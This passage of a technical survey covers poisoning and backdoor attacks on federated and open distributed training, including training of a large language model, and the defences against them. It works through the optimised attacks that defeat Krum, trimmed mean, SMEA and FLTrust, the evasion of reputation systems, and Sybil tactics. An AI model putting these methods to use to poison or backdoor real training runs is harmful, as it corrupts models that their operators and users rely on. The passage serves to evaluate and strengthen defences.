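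A separate test shows the value of modelling the attacker's response. Against an untargeted attacker that used reinforcement learning, the first version adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. A second version, trained against learning attackers, adapted quickly on both datasets. It also handled a standard untargeted attack that was not part of its training.

### When neither side sees the other's move

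*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the server's strategy. In its game, the server chooses the clients' weights, and the attacker chooses an intensity a between 0 and 1 for each client it controls. The client sends its honest gradient multiplied by 1 − 2a. At a = 0 the client behaves honestly, at 0.5 it contributes nothing, and at 1 it sends its honest gradient with the sign flipped. The attacker can therefore have its clients behave honestly some of the time to avoid suspicion.

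Neither player observes the other's choice. The server estimates how likely each client is to be hostile by checking, over the last five rounds, whether the client's model had a lower loss than the previous global model. The attacker uses losses on its own data to estimate how much weight its clients are getting. Each side adjusts its choice in small steps. The attacker's payoff is the damage it causes minus a penalty for weight that its clients lose, so the game is not zero-sum. Twarakavi and Nadendla treat the attacker as the leader because it must send its updates before the server weights them.

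Twarakavi and Nadendla used ten clients in their tests. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99% with up to seven hostile clients and fell to 10% with nine. FLTrust did better when nearly all the clients were hostile, which they attribute to its training on the server's own data. They consider this an unreasonable requirement for most deployments, but their own server also holds 1,000 labelled images, ten times FLTrust's default.

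The attack was also fairly restricted. It used the same intensity for every hostile client, starting at 0.5, where the update is zero. The server's weights settled within ten rounds, and the tests didn't cover an attacker that behaves honestly for that long and then sends reversed gradients.

### Choosing checks at random

As in the two-check game, randomising helps when each check misses an attack that another would catch and the attacker must act before the server draws a check, as it must in MixTailor. If one check is at least as good as the others against every attack, randomising cannot help the server and may hurt it. In the FedBBA game, for example, the largest λ is always best, so mixing it with smaller values would help the attacker.

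It matters what the server randomises, because blocking participants at random leaves the hostile share unchanged on average. If three of ten devices are hostile and the server blocks two at random, an average of 2.4 of the remaining eight are hostile, which is still 30%. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) compares blocking two or four participants at random in each round with blocking those that a model predicts to be malicious. As expected, the predictive method did better in the first attack scenario, where it excluded 92% to 96% of the malicious models.

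*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) combines the two ideas for networks without a central server. A participant with enough computing power audits its neighbours and rejects those below a trust threshold. It then samples from the rest with probability proportional to their trust scores. The sampling is meant to reduce selection bias rather than to make the selection unpredictable to an attacker.

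More direct evidence for secrecy comes from outside distributed training. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studies attackers that falsify a system's measurements and learn about its defence by observing it. Detection rates fell as the attackers made more observations, but they stayed much higher when the defender screened out inadequate defences and chose at random from the rest than when it always used the one with the best score. Screening also makes sense for a pool of aggregation rules, since every weak rule gives an attack some chance of succeeding.

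An attacker may be able to work out which check the server picked at random by comparing each round's new global model with the update it sent. This helps the attacker if the server keeps the same check for many rounds, but much less if the server draws again each round. Even then, the attacker can learn which checks are in the pool and look for an update that gets past most of them.

### How far an equilibrium reaches

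FedBBA's theorem shows that an attacker can't gain by choosing a different ρ, but the model leaves out other things an attacker can do. If the hostile client in the earlier example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, also multiplies its update by ten, it keeps its weight because the modelled score depends only on ρ, and it does about ten times as much damage. The kurtosis search might catch the enlarged update, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

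The result also depends on the assumed payoff. In FedBBA's model, damage is proportional to the share of poisoned data, but backdoors often need little poisoned data. In Wehbi and colleagues' tests without a defence, attack success reached 100% with at most 30% of the participants hostile, so further poisoning could not have increased it. If damage instead grows with the square root of ρ, the attacker's best response at λ = 1 is to poison a third of its data rather than half, and its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.38. The attack would be harder to notice and more harmful than in the original equilibrium.

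Li and colleagues' defence is less exposed to this problem because its simulated attackers can send any update. They also prove a limit on how much worse the defence can do against an attack that was not simulated. The limit depends on how much that attack differs from the simulated ones over the whole training run, so it is weak for long runs, where small differences in each round add up. If the rounds were independent and two attacks differed by 0.1 in each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference over 500 rounds would be at least 0.92.

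In their backdoor experiments, the results depended heavily on the simulation used to train the server's policy. When the server knew the trigger and the target class and had trained its policy on the clients' real data, it removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. When it did not know the trigger, attack success was still close to 50% at the end of training. When it knew the trigger but not the target class, results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong class. The defence improved when the server tried to recover the trigger during training and to reconstruct some of the clients' data from their updates. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed data to protect privacy, but many clients join federated learning to keep their data from the server.

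## How attackers optimise against a selection rule

Li and colleagues' simulated attackers learned by trial and error. An attacker that knows the server's rule can often skip this by calculating which updates the server will accept and sending the most harmful of them. This is the inner half of a minimax problem, where the attacker chooses its best response to a rule the server has already fixed.

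### The attacker's problem

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, state the problem in a general form. If x̄ is the average of the honest updates and F is the server's rule, the attacker solves

maximise over the hostile updates: ‖x̄ − F(honest updates, hostile updates)‖

Searching over every possible update is impractical in a model with a million parameters, so the attacker searches only for the best value of a single number, γ. Every hostile client sends the same update, x̄ + γp, where p is a fixed direction.

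The damage from an attack on a selection rule usually grows with γ until the server starts rejecting the updates. In the five-client example for SMEA, the rule that averages the subset with the smallest spread, an attacker that sends 1.40 shifts the result by 0.15. Sending 1.46 shifts it by 0.165, but at 1.47 the server drops the attacker and the error is zero. To find this limit, the attacker runs the rule on its own computer, lowering γ after a rejection, raising it after an acceptance and halving the step each time. Twenty steps narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

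The limit depends on what the server checks:

| What the server checks | Examples | What a hostile update needs | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Krum, minimum-diameter averaging | To be about as close to the other updates as honest ones are | Move parameters on which the honest clients agree |
| Direction | FLTrust, Liu and colleagues' filter | A small enough angle to the server's own update | Push sideways, and send a long update if the server does not rescale it |
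| Spread | SMEA, filtering | A place in a group whose largest variance is no higher than the honest clients' | Move in a direction where the honest clients already disagree |
| Loss on reference data | FedGreed, loss-based clustering | A low loss on the server's examples | Plant a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those examples |

A direction check with a cosine threshold of 0.90 accepts any update within 26 degrees of the reference, so the component perpendicular to the reference can be up to 44% of the update's length. FLTrust accepts any angle below 90 degrees but gives less weight to larger ones. At an angle θ, the perpendicular component is proportional to sin θ and the weight is cos θ. If the change in the total weight is small enough to ignore, the attacker's best angle is 45 degrees, where the product of sin θ and cos θ reaches its maximum of 0.5.

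### Small changes to every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a harmful update can be close to the honest ones, contrary to what early defences assumed. In the attack, every hostile client sends, for each parameter, the honest mean plus z standard deviations. Honest values vary too, so at a z of 1 or 1.5 the hostile value does not stand out.

Attackers choose z, the distance of the hostile value from the honest mean in standard deviations, so that the hostile value becomes the median. If 24 of 50 clients are hostile, the attacker needs two honest clients to lie further out, which would put 26 clients at or beyond the hostile value. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and 4% of 50 is two, so Baruch and colleagues set the limit at 1.75. However, only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, and on average only one of them would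 be that far out. The same calculation for 26 clients gives a limit of about 1.43. Baruch and colleagues used at most 1.5 in their experiments.

An attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation of all clients' updates without seeing the other clients' data. It first computes honest updates on the clients it controls, then uses the mean and standard deviation of those updates as its estimates. This works when the clients have similar data, which is also when the defences were supposed to be strongest.

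On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients hostile and z = 1, plain averaging lost 28% of that accuracy, the trimmed mean lost 45% and Krum lost 66%. Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to pick a group of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of the group, lost 52%. Krum ended at about 20%, roughly the accuracy the model reached when every client shifted its update by one standard deviation. This is expected because Krum adopts a single update unchanged, and here it chose a hostile one.

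Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attack to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. But Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure which rule is in use could have one client send an enormous update to defeat plain averaging, and use its other clients for the subtle attack.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor within the same limit. The attacker trains a model that contains the backdoor, then moves any parameter that is too far from the honest mean back to the edge of the permitted range. With 12 of 51 clients hostile and a range of only 0.2 standard deviations, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%, which might not seem suspicious when the task is new. In a stronger version of the attack on MNIST, the backdoor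 also worked every time under plain averaging.

### Tailoring the attack to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, put the server's rule inside the attacker's problem. In each round the attacker maximises

sᵀ(w − w′)

where s records whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, w is the model the server would produce without an attack, and w′ is the one it produces with it. Liu and colleagues' formula looks similar, but the server's rule does not appear in it.

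Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. With n = 100 clients, f = 20 of them hostile, each score covers 78 neighbours. If the attackers all send nearly the same update, 19 of those distances are close to zero, so a hostile update needs to be near only 59 honest ones. Fang and colleagues create the hostile update by moving every parameter of the current global model a distance λ against the direction of training. They prove an upper limit on λ, which grows with the distances between honest updates and with how far the honest clients have moved from the current model. The attacker starts at this limit and halves λ until Krum picks the hostile update.

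Attacking the trimmed mean requires a different approach, because a hostile client can do harm even when the server discards its value. Suppose a parameter is rising, four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the attacker sends 0.7. The rule removes the lowest and highest values, 0.7 and 1.3, and returns 0.97 instead of the honest average of 1.05. The attacker lowers the result because the rule also removes the honest 1.3. Sending −54 would have the same effect, but a value just outside the honest range is harder to notice.

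Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and moderately uneven data. The table gives error rates for a neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Random updates | Changed labels | Optimised, attacker sees only its own clients | Optimised, attacker sees every client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
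| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum was the weakest of the three rules, though it would have looked immune to attack in tests that used only random updates and changed labels. The attacker hardly needed to see the other clients' updates to exploit it. The existing theorems about these rules still held, but they bound the error only up to a constant, so the error can be large if the constant is large.

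Fang and colleagues also tried a defence that measures how the loss on validation data changes when the server leaves out one client. It worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later found a simple way around it. The server applies a robust rule before it measures the loss, so if all the hostile clients send enormous updates, that rule removes them and leaving one out changes almost nothing. The hostile updates then score about as well as the honest ones, and the server keeps some of them. On CIFAR-10 this cut accuracy from 66.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. They assumed that the server averages the updates it keeps. In the defence as Fang and colleagues described it, the server applies a robust rule at that stage too, which should limit the damage.

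### Attacks for an unknown rule

An attacker may not know which rule the server uses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for this case, based on the idea that most rules tolerate an update that is no further out than the honest ones. Both look for the largest γ that satisfies a limit on the hostile update m, where the xᵢ are the honest updates:

- Min-Max: the largest distance from m to any xᵢ is at most the largest distance between two honest updates.
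- Min-Sum: the sum of squared distances from m to all the xᵢ is at most the largest such sum for any honest update.

Despite its name, Min-Max is an ordinary constrained maximisation by the attacker, and the server makes no choice in it. Its constraint is also exactly what an attacker needs against minimum-diameter averaging, because hostile updates that satisfy it do not increase the diameter of the whole group.

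Both limits still let an attacker move far from the honest average in a large model. In the earlier example, 100 honest clients each differ from a common value in a different parameter, so any two are 14.1 units apart. An attacker can start at their average, move 10 units along a parameter on which they all agree, and still be only 14.1 units from each of them. Min-Sum allows almost the same distance. If ten such attackers replaced ten honest clients, a spread check would easily detect them, because the variance along that parameter would be about 9, while the honest variance is at most 1 in any direction.

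The next table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10 of 50 clients are hostile. The clients' data are similar, and the attackers know the honest updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
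| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attacks use the server's actual rule in place of the distance limits. Their effect fell by less than 2 points when the attackers saw only their own clients' data, so hiding the honest updates is a weak defence here. Hiding the rule helps somewhat more, but Min-Max and Min-Sum still do serious damage.

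The direction p can matter more than either kind of knowledge. Against Krum on MNIST, pushing directly against the average honest update raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but using only the signs of that average, which moved every parameter by the same amount, lowered accuracy by 24.1 points. Attackers can find the better direction in advance by simulating a small training run with their own clients.

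Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then built their own defence and attacked it. The server picks 10,000 parameters at random and drops the updates furthest out along the worst direction for those parameters. Their adaptive attacker knew the method but not which parameters the server had picked. On the CIFAR-10 task in the table, the attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with at least 36.8 points for tailored attacks on the older rules.

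The defence failed on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client holds one person's writing. When the attackers knew the honest updates, Min-Sum reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. When they did not, accuracy fell by at most 12.7 points. The attack designed for this defence did slightly less damage than Min-Sum, so an adaptive attack is not always the most damaging one.

### Ten clients against SMEA

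SMEA checks the spread, so the attackers above that stand out in one direction do not work against it. Boudou and colleagues found an attack that does. Their construction has a single parameter. Half of the honest clients send +C and the other half send −C, where C is the largest gradient the loss function can produce, so they disagree as much as possible.

Suppose there are ten clients and four are hostile. Three honest clients send +C and three send −C, so their average is 0 and their variance is C². In the construction, each attacker sends

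C · (1 + (n − f) / (2√(f(n − 2f)))) = C · (1 + 6/(2√8)) ≈ 2.06C

The server has to keep six updates:

| Updates kept | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All six honest clients | 0 | C² |
| Three attackers and the three clients at +C | 1.53C | 0.28C² |
| Four attackers and two clients at +C | 1.71C | 0.25C² |

SMEA chooses the last group because it has the smallest variance. That group includes every attacker and excludes all three clients at −C, so SMEA returns 1.71C, which is further from zero than anything an honest client sent. Plain averaging would have returned 0.82C.

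The attackers can raise the value they send to about 3.12C before the variance of the last group reaches C². The average is then 2.41C. This is consistent with SMEA's theorem, which bounds the error at 4.9C in this case. If the four clients could only poison their data, they could send at most C, and the server would return C.

Heterogeneity makes the attack possible, because the largest shift the attackers can cause grows in proportion to the honest clients' disagreement. If the honest clients sent +0.1C and −0.1C, that shift would be 0.24C in this construction.

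The attack also depends on the number of attackers. Four attackers outnumber each honest camp of three, so together with the +C camp they can fill a group of six without anyone from the −C camp. With only two attackers among ten clients, each honest camp has four members and the server keeps eight updates. Any group that includes both attackers then needs at least two clients from the −C camp, which raises its variance. The attackers can send at most 1.67C before the server rejects them, and the average reaches only 0.67C. In general, the construction needs f to be at least a third of n.

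In the proof by Boudou and colleagues, the attackers switch to sending an enormous value if a single honest training example changes. SMEA then drops them and returns roughly the honest average, so that one example determines whether the model moves by 1.71C in every round or hardly moves.

### How privacy noise changes the attacker's room

Clients often add random noise to their updates so that the server can't infer their data, a practice called local differential privacy. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* shows that this noise has two opposite effects on an attack against SMEA.

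Noise spreads out the honest updates, so the server tolerates hostile updates that are further away. For noise of standard deviation σ, the extra distance is proportional to σ · (1 + √(d/(n − f))), where d is the number of parameters and n − f is the number of honest clients. The factor in brackets is 3.9 for 50 parameters and six honest clients, and would be about 67 for the classifier with 431,080 parameters and 100 honest clients.

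But the noise also hides individual training examples, and with enough of it the attackers can't detect whether one example has changed, which the attack requires. When privacy is weak, the first effect dominates, and the generalisation error (the gap between performance on training data and on new data) grows in proportion to the noise. When privacy is strong, the attackers are mostly guessing, and the error falls towards zero as the noise increases.

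The experiments used seven clients, usually with one hostile, because SMEA is too slow for many more. In each round, the attacker searched for the most damaging update that SMEA would still accept. On synthetic data and MNIST, the generalisation error rose and then fell as noise increased, as predicted, and CIFAR-10 showed a similar but less regular pattern. Heavy noise also makes training less accurate, so it isn't a defence. The privacy levels people use in practice are usually in the weak range, where more noise helps the attacker.

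### What an adaptive test has to include

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks does not test it in the minimax sense. In the two-check game, a test that used only an oversized update would show no loss for the size check, but its worst-case loss is 3. *United We Defend* (2026), which concerns attacks that reveal whether an example was in the training data, states the usual standard that the adversary knows the whole defence and can change its method in response. If the server chooses its rule at random, the attacker should know the possible rules and their odds but not which one was drawn.

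The attacker also has to solve a new problem for each defence. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) describes a defence that looks for changes in how much each input feature contributes to the model's predictions. The paper's adaptive attacker poisons the model while keeping those changes below the detection threshold. This attack lowered accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for an attacker that ignored the check. The difference is the damage the attacker gives up to avoid detection. The 12.3% is only a lower limit on the worst case, since a better search might find a more harmful update. An upper limit requires a proof, such as the one behind SMEA's limit of 4.9C in the ten-client example.

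An attacker facing a defence that combines several methods has to optimise against all of them together. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) examines FLAME, which clusters updates by angle, limits their length and adds noise. Each part stops a different kind of attack, but the combination is still vulnerable to many attackers that send small updates.

*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing defences, automates some of this work. It includes versions of two standard attacks, one of them from *A Little Is Enough*, that adjust their strength γ to the updates in each round. They do not optimise the direction, however, and the results for Krum on MNIST show that a test with the wrong direction can make an attack look beneficial. An adequate test should therefore try several directions and report the worst result instead of the average.

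A test should also vary the attacker's aim and timing, because a rule can withstand one attack schedule and fail against another. *BackFed* (2025) compares defences against backdoors under common conditions and finds that no robust aggregation rule reliably stops attacks that optimise their trigger, although RLR did so on the FEMNIST dataset. Krum held up when attackers took part over many rounds with updates of ordinary size. It failed when they attacked once with enlarged updates, because these were closer to one another than the honest updates were.

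Testing a defence against different proportions of hostile clients, including some above the f that the server assumes, shows where it begins to fail. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), an optimised attack got past all three baseline defences once more than 30% of clients were hostile, but Krum already did badly on MNIST at 5%. The clients' data should range from similar to very different, because ordinary differences between clients can look like an attack, as *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) notes. The comparison should also include plain averaging, which beat every robust rule in one of the experiments above. Most of these attacks choose the best update for the current round, but *PoisonedFL* (2024) coordinates its updates across many rounds, so a defence that limits the damage in each round may still allow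 it to build up.

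## Selecting clients over many rounds

Training runs last for hundreds or thousands of rounds, which gives the server time to build up a record of each client. An attacker can also use that time to earn trust before attacking, or to spread the damage over many small updates. Which side benefits more depends largely on whether the server tracks which client sent each update and whether clients can change their identities.

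### Small biases that add up

A malicious update that stays within the ordinary noise of honest updates does little harm in one round. Over many rounds, however, the attackers' bias accumulates while the noise cancels out. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a rule that ignores past rounds cannot fully correct for this. The theorem covers every rule whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names separately in each round. These rules include Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, as well as SMEA, since it uses only the current round's updates.

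Suppose 100 clients are training a model with one parameter. In one situation, everyone is honest but the gradients are noisy, so each client sends 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise sends 0. The correct average is 1. In another, 80 honest clients always send 0, and 20 attackers take turns so that about ten of them send 10 in each round. The correct average is 0. The server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s in both cases. If it can't identify which client sent each gradient, it can't distinguish the two cases, so whatever it returns is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however long training lasts. Tracking each client across rounds would soon reveal that 80 of them never send a 10 in the second case.

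For strongly convex losses, the remaining error can be at least of order εσ²/μ, where ε is the contamination fraction, σ² is the variance of an honest client's gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = (1 − β)·gₜ + β·mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, the moving average covers roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls to about 1/19 of the original and its standard deviation to 23%. An attacker that hid 1.5 standard deviations from the honest mean would now be 6.5 standard deviations away at the same distance. A Byzantine client can ignore the formula and send anything, but it must stay much closer to the honest mean to avoid detection.

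With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to √(σ²(1/n + ε)/T), where T is the number of rounds, so it approaches zero as training continues. Adding clients helps much less. With 10% contamination, going from 100 clients to an unlimited number lowers this expression by only about 5%.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved five robust rules against four kinds of attack. The best of the five was Karimireddy and colleagues' own rule, centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result and limits how far any client can move the new result from it. Attackers can also see that starting point, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack that uses the momentum the server broadcasts to get around centred clipping.

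The proof assumes that honest clients have similar data, that all of them take part in every round, and that the hostile clients stay the same throughout. The second assumption rarely holds in federated learning.

### The risk of drawing a bad sample

A server with many clients usually hears from only a few of them in each round. Suppose 15 of 50 clients are hostile and the server draws ten at random. The probability that exactly k of the ten are hostile is

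C(15, k) · C(35, 10 − k) / C(50, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the values for k from 5 to 10 gives 12.5%. In about one round in eight, then, at least half the sample is hostile, and a rule that needs an honest majority guarantees nothing. The attackers have a strict majority in 3.0% of rounds. Larger samples reduce the risk quickly:

| Clients drawn from the 50 | Rounds in which at least half are hostile | Chance of at least one such round in 100 |
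|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | almost certain |
| 20 | 1.4% | 76% |
| 30 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 31 or more | none | 0% |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn this into a general condition. To have an honest majority in all T rounds with probability p, it is enough to draw about

ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2 clients, where D = −½ ln(4ε(1 − ε))

For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 26 clients if 10% of all clients are hostile, 57 if 20% are, 143 if 30% are and 601 if 40% are. These numbers do not depend on the total number of clients, so if 20% are hostile, 57 is enough for a thousand clients or a million. For a small group, the formula overestimates how many are needed. In the 50-client example it gives 124, so the server would have to use everyone, although the direct count shows that 30 are enough for 100 rounds. Allouah and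 colleagues also prove that the formula's number is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method sampling clients uniformly could use.

The smallest safe sample still gives a weak guarantee. In one of their experiments, 15 of 150 clients were hostile and the server drew 26 per round, so it had to allow for up to 11 hostile clients in a sample. SMEA's formula gives a coefficient κ of 0.56 when 10% of the updates are hostile and 41 when 11 of 26 are. With a larger sample, the share of hostile clients that the server must allow for is closer to the true share. Beyond a second threshold, a larger sample improves the error bound by at most a constant factor. That threshold is 186 clients if 20% of all clients are hostile and training runs for 500 rounds.

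Sampling also makes momentum impractical. A server that draws 57 of 1,000 clients for 500 rounds samples each one about 28 times, or once every 17 or 18 rounds, and the model changes in between. If it draws 57 from a million, about 97% of the clients never take part, so there is no history to use. Allouah and colleagues show that several training steps within a round can provide some of the same benefit. With K steps and a small enough step size, the error due to attackers is proportional to κ(σ²/K + ζ²), where ζ² measures heterogeneity. The extra steps average out the noise but don't reduce the error from differences between the clients' data. In the experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

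### Choosing clients by their record

Random sampling keeps selecting clients that the server has already caught misbehaving. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu et al., 2022) treats client selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to ones that have paid out.

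In MAB-RFL, the server counts how often it has judged each client's updates benign (B) and malicious (M), with both counts starting at 1. In each round, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for each client from a Beta(B, M) distribution and includes the client with that probability. The distribution's average is B/(B + M), so a new client has a 50% chance of selection, and one judged benign nine times and malicious once has an 83% chance. The distribution is wide when the counts are small, so a client that the server knows little about still gets chances to show that its updates are benign.

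Two filters produce the verdicts. The first detects collusion by linking any two updates whose directions are unusually similar and rejecting the largest linked group. The second compresses the remaining updates to their main features, divides them into two clusters, and rejects the smaller cluster if the clusters' directions differ enough. This second filter therefore relies on most of the remaining updates being honest.

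Wan and colleagues tested MAB-RFL with 50 clients and uneven data for 100 rounds. With 24 hostile clients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 67.9% and 73.8% under three attacks, compared with 77.0% for plain averaging without an attack. Median aggregation fell to 10%, no better than guessing, under two of the three attacks. One of the attacks exploited the collusion filter. Half of the hostile clients sent a harmful update, and the other half copied an honest client's update. The copies and their original could then form the largest group, which the filter would reject while letting the harmful half through.

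Imitating an honest client also damages that client's record, because the server gives it a bad verdict along with its imitators. An attacker that can see honest updates before sending its own could therefore use some of its clients to keep honest ones out of later rounds.

A more obvious weakness is that a client with a long good record takes a long time to lose it. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called FPD. The server keeps one record of all a client's verdicts and another of its last ten, and uses whichever record has the lower share of good verdicts. The table gives the average chance of selection under both methods.

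| Client's record | MAB-RFL | FPD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 good verdicts | 98% | 92% |
| 50 good, then 5 bad | 89% | 50% |
| 50 good, then 10 bad | 82% | 8% |
| One bad in every five, over 50 rounds | 79% | 75% |
| 10 bad | 8% | 8% |
| 10 bad, then rejoins under a new name | 50% | 50% |

FPD responds much faster to an attacker that waits and then attacks continuously. It does little against one that attacks every fifth round, because that attacker's recent record is no worse than its overall record. Neither method defends against a client that comes back under a new name.

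The table also assumes that the filters catch every harmful update. An attack that gets past them earns a good verdict, so a reputation built on these verdicts makes the attacker more likely to be chosen again. If the verdicts are reliable, selection can greatly reduce the hostile share of the sample. With 15 hostile clients at 8% and 35 honest ones at 92%, that share falls from 30% to about 4%.

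Most of FPD's protection came from its filters. With 30% of clients hostile on CIFAR-10, removing reputation-based selection lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the attack. Removing the outlier filter lowered it by 10.5 points when attackers changed labels. FPD also lets every client take part in the first ten rounds so that the server can gather information about them. A patient attacker would therefore know when to behave well.

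Neither paper tested an attacker that waits, alternates or rejoins, although the 2023 paper justifies its second record by the need to handle attackers that wait. That paper did test a mix of two attacks, but the attackers used them simultaneously, half using each. The experiments therefore support using the filters against persistent attackers, while the argument for the memory relies mainly on the arithmetic.

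### Learning how much to trust

A server can train a program to adjust its trust in each client, instead of using a fixed formula. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. The server checks each update's direction, size and effect on validation accuracy, and combines these with its earlier beliefs about the client. The program then raises, lowers or keeps the client's trust score, which becomes the weight of the client's update in the average.

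The underlying rule multiplies trust by 1 − 0.3A + 0.2C, where A measures how abnormal the update looks and C how much it contributes. If both run from 0 to 1, the worst update reduces trust from 1 to 0.7, and two very good ones bring it back to 1. Under this rule alone, an attacker could attack every third round and keep its trust at 0.7 or above. The learned program might react more strongly, but Palit did not test it against such an attacker, or against the reconnecting attackers and multi-round attacks that the paper mentions.

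Results were poor even in the standard test, in which ten clients trained on CIFAR-10, with five taking part in each round and 20% hostile. The backdoor attack's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 20% in the tenth and 43% in the fiftieth. Meanwhile, the probability that a hostile client looked more suspicious than an honest one fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. It should have risen as evidence accumulated. One possible reason it fell is that the experiment assigned the hostile role afresh in each round, according to a vulnerability score. If the role moved between clients, past behaviour would have been a poor guide.

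In *OptiGradTrust*, Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025) also use reinforcement learning, along with six measurements of each update, to set trust weights. They describe the method as adapting to evolving attacks, but the five attacks in their threat model are fixed manipulations, such as enlarging an update or reversing its sign. They also assume that at most 30% of clients are hostile.

### When a client can change its name

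A client's record is useful only if the client keeps the same identity from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different clients can be hostile in each round, their impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. A single attacker that changes its identity after each attack has much the same effect.

Attackers can also hold several names at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. If each of the 15 attackers among 50 clients registers one extra name, their share of the names rises from 30% to 46%. With two extra names each, they have a majority of 56%.

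Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. That is easy for a group of hospitals, but it conflicts with letting anyone join. An open system can instead make newcomers earn their influence, though this means honest newcomers have to wait.

### Open training of language models

The open training runs described below rely on payments, spot checks and admission rules rather than a minimax criterion for selecting participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe Gauntlet, the scoring system later used for Covenant-72B, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). They first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who registered. The model did about as well on three standard benchmarks as one trained centrally for the same number of steps.

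Gauntlet scores a client by how much its update lowers the model's loss on a random sample of data. These scores are very noisy, so the system ranks the clients tested in each round and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating method for multiplayer games. It multiplies the rating by a running measure of whether the client trained on its assigned data. Each time a client fails a quick check, for instance by uploading late or using an outdated model, that measure drops by a quarter. The 15 clients with the highest final scores each get a weight of 1/15, and the rest get zero.

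A new client starts with a score of zero, so an attacker that returns under a new name has to build up its score again. The payments also discourage a client from using several names, because they are proportional to the square of the difference between a client's score and the lowest score in the group. If one client scores 10 above the lowest, and splitting its hardware among ten names would put each only 1 above, the single client earns ten times as much as the ten together.

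An attacker that doesn't care about the money can ignore this incentive. The average gives equal weight to each of the top 15 accounts, so an attacker with eight of them would hold a majority. Running them could be expensive, since each has to do enough useful work to earn its place. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, so a majority would have taken nine participants and about 72 chips.

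A more practical attack is to build up a good rating before sending a harmful update. In the 2025 run, the validators tested the loss of only five clients per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each average did not get that test in that round. Quick checks covered all 15, but they would not catch a harmful update that arrived on time and in the right format. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a client could send one bad update before its score fell, and that the system may fail to detect some malicious behaviour. To limit the damage, the server scales all updates to the same size. The paper's simulations included a client that processed twice as much data and one that fell three rounds behind, but no client that attacked after building up a good rating.

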